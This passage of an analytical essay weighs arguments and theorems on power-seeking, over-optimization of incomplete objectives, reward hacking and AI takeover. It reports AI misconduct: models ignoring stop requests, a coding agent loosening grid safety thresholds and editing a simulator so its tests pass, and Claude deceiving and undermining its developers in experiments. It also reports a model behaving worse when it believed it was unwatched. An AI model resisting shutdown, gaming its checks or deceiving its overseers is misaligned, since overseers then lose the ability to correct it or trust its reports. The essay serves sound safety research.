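| Theorems of Turner and colleagues (2021), Krakovna and Kramár, and Tarsney | Yes | No | Yes, about where the agent ends up |
| Turner and Tadepalli's generalization | No, but the agent must select between outcomes | No | Yes, about where the agent ends up |
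| Thornley's theorems about preferences over lifespans | Yes, in the sense that it can compare every pair of options | No | Yes, and a more patient agent will pay more to influence the button |
| Current models that ignore stop requests | No | No | Only until the task is finished |

None of them needs a narrow goal, but a narrow goal makes power-seeking more likely because the agent has nothing to weigh against it. Extra concerns help only if they weigh heavily enough against seizing power or resisting shutdown. At the fork, an agent with an aversion of 0.5 still went right in more than a quarter of cases.

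## Over-optimization of an incomplete objective

An agent with many goals can still destroy something that none of them covers. If it optimizes for those goals hard enough, it may use up whatever that thing depends on, even if it has no hostility towards people.

### From paperclips to fragile value

The paperclip maximizer comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). According to the reference entry *paperclip maximizer*, a version with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. A far more capable version would consume resources that people need to survive. Nobody is likely to build such a machine. The example uses paperclips partly because making them, unlike curing cancer, has little emotional pull.

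Giving the machine a better goal may not solve the problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells an example of Yudkowsky's in which designers ask an AI to make people happy. The AI measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and fills the universe with tiny smileys. Critics reply that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make such a stupid mistake. It would probably understand what its designers meant, but it wouldn't necessarily act on that understanding.

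In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that value is "fragile", so even a nearly complete set of human values might not be enough. A mind with all our values except a dislike of boredom might replay its single best experience forever. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible. He claimed that more than one such omission could make the future worthless, not that every omission would. Another reference entry, *complexity of value*, compares leaving out one value to getting one digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend.

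The phone-number analogy assumes that leaving any one value out of the objective ruins the outcome, just as a missing digit stops a call from going through. Leaving out some values might make the outcome only slightly worse.

### Twelve units and three goods

For example, an agent might have 12 units of a resource to divide among food, housing and medicine. People care about all three equally, so the best split is 4, 4, 4. The agent cares only about food and housing, with diminishing returns to each, so it chooses 6, 6, 0. The size of the loss depends on how the three amounts combine into the true value. If the true value is the sum of their square roots, plenty of food can partly make up for a lack of medicine. If it is their product, the value is zero without medicine, however much food and housing people have.

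| Food, housing, medicine | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (best) | 6 | 64 |
| 6, 6, 0 (agent ignores medicine) | 4.9 | 0 |
| 5⅓, 5⅓, 1⅓ (agent gives medicine half weight) | 5.8 | 38 |

The agent that ignores medicine has two drives, and adding a hundred more wouldn't help unless one of them covered medicine. The agent in the last row maximizes √food + √housing + ½√medicine. By either measure, caring too little about medicine does much less damage than not caring at all. The argument is therefore stronger for values that an AI lacks completely than for values it has slightly wrong.

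Whether the agent's drives are ever satisfied also matters. An agent that wants only 4 units of food and 4 of housing will stop after using 8. That leaves the other 4 for medicine, so nothing has to be lost.

The example keeps the supply fixed, but a capable AI might increase it. If the agent doubles the supply to 24 units and chooses 12, 12, 0, the sum of square roots is 6.9, which is higher than the original best of 6. The product is still zero, so growth can make up for an omission only if people can do without the omitted good.

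### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this argument. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. People care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum.
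4. The robot's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it increases whenever any of those J attributes does.
5. The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as it can get, or keeps raising it without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes.

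This may not be a disaster, because the minimum could be tolerable. The main theorem therefore needs two more conditions. First, for any level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any change that takes the world too far in any direction is either impossible or leaves it worse than that level. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimization then eventually pushes people's utility below the chosen level, whichever attributes the designer includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that without the first condition there is no such general guarantee.

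In the example with three goods, the minimum amount of medicine is 0, so the sum of square roots can't fall below 4.9 once the agent has chosen its preferred split. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if some omitted attribute can get very bad. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is satisfied with 4 units of food, because assumption 4 requires that more always counts as better.

Optimizing an incomplete objective may raise utility before lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content and affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because these are easier to measure. If the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and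 wellbeing, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and wellbeing reach zero. Someone who evaluated the system only while utility was rising would conclude that it worked well.

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out, but designers would struggle to enforce this for things they haven't thought of. Another is to update the objective regularly. Designers could include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, let the robot make a small improvement, then choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The robot also has to let people change its objective, so this remedy depends on solving much of the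 shutdown problem.

NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, but the meta-review notes a concern about whether the results apply to real systems. The most important reason for doubt is that the results assume unlimited optimization. Developers usually stop training long before the score reaches its maximum, and the trained system may not go on maximizing that score.

### When an omission does no harm

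An incomplete objective isn't always dangerous. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Its example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom still leaves out the kitchen, but it isn't hackable, because no combination with a higher proxy score is worse for the owner than one with a lower score.

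Small changes can remove this safety. If the robot can choose at random, it might clean only the attic, and only half the time. The proxy gives this policy half a point and nothing for always cleaning the kitchen, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that once we allow all such random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. For any finite set of policies, some unhackable pair of rewards meets neither condition.

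This standard is demanding because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, even if training would never lead from the better policy to the worse one. The robot that earns points for cleaning the attic and the bedroom would probably clean both. It gains nothing by making the kitchen dirtier, unlike the agent that took resources away from medicine. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward becomes more dangerous if cleaning one room uses up time or supplies needed for another.

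This sometimes happens in actual training. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others, who built flawed rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

### How much would designers have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would need to put into an objective to make it safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and are fixed before the agent learns about its environment. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an energy grid earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix either problem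 once they knew about it, but couldn't list every such problem in advance.

When the objective is incomplete, an incompetent agent is much safer than a competent one. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random scoring of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images.

Marklund and colleagues prove that to keep a fully capable agent above a safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least

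(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what people want. Here v is roughly the true value we would get from an agent that optimized an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities V and v. In effect, the designers have to identify safe outcomes, and they need about 1/p of them because the agent probably can't achieve any given one.

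Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound can be much smaller, because identifying some safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to bring about.

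The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same value, and argue that the number of groups needed could still be huge. But human preferences have patterns that extend across such groups. For example, someone who dislikes one kind of blackout probably dislikes other kinds too.

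Heylighen thinks language models avoid much of the problem because they absorb human values from text. This is a good reason to expect fewer values to be left out entirely than in a hand-written objective. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate a complete utility function in an open environment, and concludes that the usual scenario of a dangerous maximizer is impossible. This argument is less reassuring, because a machine could still pursue an incomplete objective that was easy to compute.

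### From lost value to extinction

An AI could make the world much worse without killing everyone, so the argument for extinction needs further steps. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They don't take a position on whether it is true. The argument they analyse has four premises:

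1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect.
2. An imperfect goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or use it as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and surroundings. The agent might also kill people to stop them from interfering.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It could work through people or organizations, build copies and tools, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

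The hypothesis concerns the limit of extreme optimization, so even if it is true, it doesn't tell us how much optimization would be dangerous.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that a mathematical model could help us evaluate these premises only if it represented what they describe. Humans and happiness couldn't be basic ingredients of the model, because premise 1 is about the difficulty of defining them. The model would have to let the agent take apart almost anything, make extinction possible, and include some way around the restrictions. It would also need to be reasonably realistic, yet simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are nearly optimal, and it is hard to meet all these requirements at once.

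Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model represents each thing people care about as a number from the start, so it doesn't answer objections to that assumption. It supports the claim that extreme optimization can ruin what an objective omits. To conclude that everyone would die, we also need evidence that the objective omits something people can't live without, and that nobody could stop the agent from using it up.

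### Agents that stop at enough

If unlimited optimization causes the damage, we could try to build agents that stop earlier. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. But a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least 4 units each of food and housing might still choose 6 units of each and none of a third good that its criterion omits. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking also applies to agents that pick at random among good-enough outcomes.

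Even an agent that wants exactly 4 units of each might not stop there. If it tries to maximize the probability that it has them, it is still a maximizer, and it can use the remaining resources on guards, spare supplies and better scales. To avoid this, it must also be satisfied with being, say, 99 percent sure.

Quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, choose at random from the top few percent of options. The safety of this method depends on where the options come from. Suppose an agent starts with plans that people might carry out, one in 10,000 of which would be disastrous. If the agent picks at random from the best-scoring 10 percent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, even if every disastrous plan scores highly. A maximizer would pick the top plan, which might well be one of the disastrous ones.

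Being more selective makes a quantilizer more useful but less safe. If it chose from only the top 0.01 percent, every option left could be disastrous. The risk also builds up over time, since 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, give about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. And if people would almost never think of a plan that cures a disease, a quantilizer that imitates their plans probably won't find one either.

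Marklund and colleagues study a similar compromise, in which the agent maximizes its proxy minus a penalty, like the one used in language model training, for straying from a harmless starting policy. Under a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", which holds under mild conditions, optimizing even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the starting policy if the strength of optimization is right. But designers still have to find the right strength, and limiting the agent also limits the good it can do.

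Another approach is to reward balance. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores language models on seven dimensions of human flourishing and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score on any one dimension more than an ordinary average does. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would average 79 but have a geometric mean of 66. The geometric mean protects only the dimensions in the score. The benchmark doesn't measure the models' energy use or carbon emissions, for example, so a model could improve its score while those got worse.

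Homeostatic objectives set a target for each quantity and penalize both too little and too much, as with the four internal levels of Dulberg's agents. Heylighen describes a similar idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. An agent with a homeostatic objective has no reason to turn the world into food once it has enough. However, it may still use a lot of resources to protect its levels from disturbances, and it has no reason to protect things for which no target was set.

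### Language models in tasks that need balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could pursue balanced objectives over 100 steps. Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept one quantity close to its target of 100 but ended with the other almost 11,000 above target.

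In another task, the models divided 10 units between two objectives at each step, with diminishing returns to each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 on it gave everything to one objective and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

The balanced behaviour would also have earned the most reward, so these failures weren't specification gaming. An agent that was good at maximizing the stated reward would have avoided them. The results show that a model can neglect something even when its objective includes it, which is a different problem from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

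Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models might assume by default that more is always better, or their training might have combined different aims in a simple weighted sum, which can favour putting everything into one of them. The models might also just have copied their own recent actions. Late in the run that ended almost 11,000 above target, GPT-4o mini chose to consume 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units, and it may simply have been continuing a number series.

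Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times per model and didn't report overall failure rates, and the two models they tested are much weaker than current ones. But *SimulCost* (2026), a newer benchmark in which language models choose settings for physics simulations, found related behaviour. Some models kept looking for the best settings after finding adequate ones, although their instructions warned that every attempt added to the cost. Models also chose much finer simulations than they needed, especially on easy problems.

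## Arguments for danger from AI systems with many motives

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects to a familiar argument for catastrophe but still thinks a model with many motives could kill everyone. The argument starts from the claim that developers train AI on a huge variety of tasks, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. On this argument, the AI therefore learns to want power, or to plan in ways that lead to it, and eventually takes over the world. Amodei thinks this rests on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose whatever means serve it best.

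### Motives learned from text

Amodei's evidence comes partly from Anthropic's research on personas. In pretraining, a model learns many personas, or characters, along with their human-like motives. Amodei reports that later training seems to do more to select among these personas than to give the model a new goal. This training can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone, which could lead it to discover power-seeking.

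In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Cheating then no longer implied anything bad about Claude's character.

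If cheating earned the same reward under both instructions, reward alone can't explain the difference. A persona could explain it, but so could the simpler fact that training rewarded disobedience under the first instruction and obedience under the second. Amodei mentions a broader hypothesis, that the mechanisms driving Claude began as ways to simulate characters, and says Anthropic is still working on ways to test it.

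He takes all this to refute the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. But models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be focused and persistent, and some destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating the other players. Training might give it a paranoid or violent character. It might also enjoy power for its own sake, as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could achieve as one. Explaining such a model wouldn't require the theorems about power-seeking, which treat power as a means to something else.

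Milder versions have already occurred in the laboratory. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. Critics say that experiments like this entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar, unnoticed traps, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. Testing might also miss the problem, because a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it.

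This argument needs fewer assumptions than the one Amodei rejects, but it also supports a weaker prediction. He doesn't estimate what fraction of strange behaviours would be both persistent and destructive, and it could be tiny. Even then, there is reason for concern because AI companies use similar training methods, so the same flaw could appear in many systems at once.

### Does the usual argument assume one goal?

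Yudkowsky replied that the danger doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. He said that he and others described an AI with one goal because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would produce the same result as long as none of them was a future full of happy people who care about each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's description a "clear strawmanning" and adds that power is especially useful to an agent that is still unsure what its goals are. He also quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of asking for definitive proof of danger when developers should have to show that their project is safe.

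The critics are right that the argument doesn't need a single narrow goal. One commenter nevertheless defended Amodei, because an AI with several goals can end up behaving as if it had only one. Suppose it splits its resources between paperclips and staples, and its utility is

√p + ln s

where p is the amount it spends on paperclips and s the amount on staples. The best split has s = 2√p. With 120 units, the AI spends 100 on paperclips and 20 on staples. With 10,200 units, it spends 10,000 and 200, so the share for staples falls from 17 percent to 2 percent. The commenter concluded that single-mindedness is something Yudkowsky argues for, not something he assumes.

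But the amount spent on staples still grew tenfold. If people's welfare replaced staples in this formula, people would get a shrinking share of a growing total, and might do very well. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that the AI have no concern for people, or have it in a form that doesn't help them. He thinks the chance that uncontrolled goals include the right one is about zero, whether there is one goal or a hundred.

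If each of n goals independently has probability q of being the right one, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a hundred goals, this is 0.01 percent if q is one in a million, but 63 percent if q is 1 percent. So the number of goals can matter a lot unless q is tiny. We might expect training on human text to raise q. Yudkowsky compares this to monkeys that type letters in the patterns typical of English, which are far more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but still never will. The comparison is apt if concern for people requires a great many details to be exactly right, but misleading if such concern is a common human motive that a model can learn as a whole, as Amodei's account of personas suggests.

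The critics have a weaker answer to Amodei's other point, that models don't choose everything they do by reasoning back from a goal. A programming agent might understand that seizing more computers would help it finish but have no inclination to do it, because training has shaped it to write code. Mowshowitz argues that even an AI guided by virtues or rules would see that it is good to become more powerful. He also expects human-like psychology to fall away as AI improves, because it is a way of coping with limitations and because people who master a field behave closer to optimally within it. But mastery more clearly changes how well people pursue their aims than what those aims are. A chess champion can play nearly perfect moves without caring any less about her family.

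### Many preferences and no room for people

Yudkowsky and Soares make the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. We can reconstruct it in five steps:

1. Training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange preferences that happened to produce good behaviour in training.
2. At least one of these preferences is probably open-ended, so the AI can always do slightly better with more matter and energy.
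3. A superintelligent AI could take that matter and energy from us.
4. Flourishing people are almost never the most efficient way to satisfy a preference for something else.
5. People will therefore flourish only if the AI wants exactly that, and current methods are unlikely to produce an AI that does.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* illustrates the first step with an AI that gains more control over its surroundings than it had in training. The AI might then pursue something as different from human flourishing as sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is from sugar.

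The second step of the argument is that having many motives makes an AI more dangerous. If each preference has a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, an AI with one preference can probably be satisfied, but an AI with a hundred independent preferences has a 99.4 percent chance of having at least one open-ended preference. By the same arithmetic, a hundred preferences are more likely to include some concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore works only if almost any open-ended preference is enough to make the AI want our resources, while concern for people helps us only if it takes the right form.

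Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement. Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences might distort this one. People who want to conserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise edit them to suit its tastes. The AI might also interpret the preference badly. It could grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction, or govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

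They also don't expect smarter AIs, or more of them, to solve the problem. *Orthogonality* argues that an agent can understand kindness without valuing it. *What if there are lots of different AIs?* argues that a thousand AIs with slightly different odd goals would be no better for us than one, unless some of them specifically wanted people to flourish.

The supplement makes a good case that a little concern isn't automatically enough, but a list of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely they are. People would object to most of the outcomes on the list, and an AI that cared about what people mean by "what they want" would take those objections into account. Here, unlike in the arguments about the fragility of value, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could in principle build such an AI without listing every human value. They doubt that anyone can do it with current training methods,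 so the argument again depends on how strange the resulting motives would be.

### How human-like must an AI's motives be?

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks AI motives may well be strange. He also accepts that if an AI optimized the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be roughly worthless to us. But he is less sure than they are about how alien the motives would be. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of doing so. But language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training can build on them.

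His main objection is that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they could trust with the whole future. An open-ended preference gives an AI some reason to want power, but the AI may have stronger reasons not to try to seize it, such as an aversion to the methods or to the consequences of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows only if seizing power has almost no downside for the AI.

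Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose success is worth 10 to the AI, failure costs it 30, and its dislike of the methods costs it 2 either way. If it has a 70 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 − 2 = −4

so it doesn't try. At 99 percent, the attempt is worth 7.6, and the same AI with the same motives tries to take over. Carlsmith's objection is therefore most persuasive for AI of intermediate ability. He cares most about those systems, because he hopes they can help people make their successors safe.

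He thinks the most useful restraints concern actions, not long-term outcomes. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if it will tell five lies later as a result. An agent that wanted to minimize its lies would lie once now to avoid lying five times later.

Restraints like this might work even if the AI's concepts differ somewhat from ours. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it meets. Similarly, image classifiers can make mistakes about cats that no person would make, but still label most new photographs correctly. Searching for the image a classifier rates as most cat-like would cause more trouble, because a search for extremes tends to find cases where the classifier's concept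 of a cat differs from ours.

The comparison with a classifier of cat photographs is limited, because an AI with a long-term goal may search for plans that its restraints fail to rule out. It could find exactly the cases where schmonesty permits a lie, whereas the photographs aren't chosen to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith discusses this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Even an AI that had a perfectly human concept of honesty and never lied might find a way to take over.

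Carlsmith lists other difficulties. If a restraint has too little weight, the AI will override it when the stakes are high, and if it has too much, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. The AI's understanding of the world might also change so much that its old concept of lying no longer applies in the same way. Developers can reduce the pressure on these restraints by giving fewer systems long-term goals, but Carlsmith expects them to want some AI that can pursue results over years. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, yet he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain AI that is smarter than people.

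### People's desire for approval

Steven Byrnes thinks people owe much of their restraint to a part of the brain's reward system that powerful AI would probably lack. He calls it "Approval Reward". When you and a friend are talking and paying attention to each other, your brain produces a reward if she seems pleased and the opposite if she seems upset. This response then spreads to situations where you only imagine what she, or someone you admire, would think. Byrnes suspects that it operates thousands of times a day.

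He uses Approval Reward to explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. It also makes long-term plans easier to stick to, since someone saving for a car can feel proud today. And it explains why people often welcome changes in their own values, since people they admire might approve. An agent without Approval Reward would lack this reason to let its goals change.

Ordinary reinforcement learning might not have this effect. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He expects powerful AI that learns by reinforcement and plans ahead to be ruthless by default,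 and says that older systems of this kind pursued their scores ruthlessly. Byrnes thinks an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one with a single goal, because it would still lack any concern for people.

One reader found it strange to treat ruthlessness as the default when humans, the only general intelligence we know, are mostly sociable. The reader added that an AI would need to understand people deeply to outmanoeuvre them, and that in people such understanding tends to come with empathy. Byrnes replied that some people are sociopaths, and that ordinary people can understand their enemies' feelings and use them to hurt them. These examples show that someone can understand people without feeling compassion for them, but not which combination of understanding and compassion a particular training method would produce.

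Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes doesn't know whether developers could make it work in AI. An AI might deceive people to win their approval, or it might not care about their opinion at all.

### Would language models become ruthless?

Language models show signs of wanting approval, which Byrnes attributes to their imitation of people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that AI can get impressive abilities only by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about the results it wants. He thinks today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation. If that continues, he expects a different kind of AI to overtake them, because they will never get far beyond what people already know. He thinks developers could take language models further only by using the second method, which would make the models ruthless too.

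Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make progress comparable to human civilization's, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to select ideas based on whether they help achieve goals, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

A commenter replied that the models might keep human-like goals as they became better at planning. People invented science by pursuing goals and still kept their social instincts, so a model that learned to imitate the whole process might keep both the pursuit of goals and the social instincts.

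Recent results in mathematics make it hard to maintain the first half of Byrnes's argument, that models can't get well beyond what people have written. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and AI has since solved several famous ones. Byrnes could answer that proofs can be checked, so training can reward results directly instead of relying on human examples. The question would then be whether such training gradually removes the motives the model learned from people. OpenAI's o3 paid more attention to its grader as training went on, which suggests that training can strengthen a competing motive but doesn't show that the others disappeared.

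### Several motives, one dominant motive or one scale

These arguments don't need the AI to have one overall goal, but they do need other things:

| Argument | Several motives? | One dominant motive? | A single scale? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a destructive persona | No | Only while the AI does the damage | No | Behaviour that persists long enough to cause a disaster |
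| Yudkowsky and Soares: no room for people | No, but they make an open-ended preference more likely | No | Not if taking resources costs the AI nothing it cares about | No concern for people of the right kind, and enough power to take over |
| Byrnes: ruthless planning | No | No | No | Choosing actions by their results, without concern for people |

An AI that can't rank its goals against each other may still want resources that serve them all, just as it may still resist shutdown. But if taking those resources means lying or risking shutdown, what it does depends on how it handles the conflict. It might compare everything on a single scale, as in the example with the 70 and 99 percent chances of success, or it might follow a rule against lying that no number of paperclips can outweigh.

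Mowshowitz claims that in a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal. This claim assumes more, because it requires the AI to weigh all its goals on a single scale. Even then, a weighted sum of the goals would depend on people's welfare if welfare was one of them.
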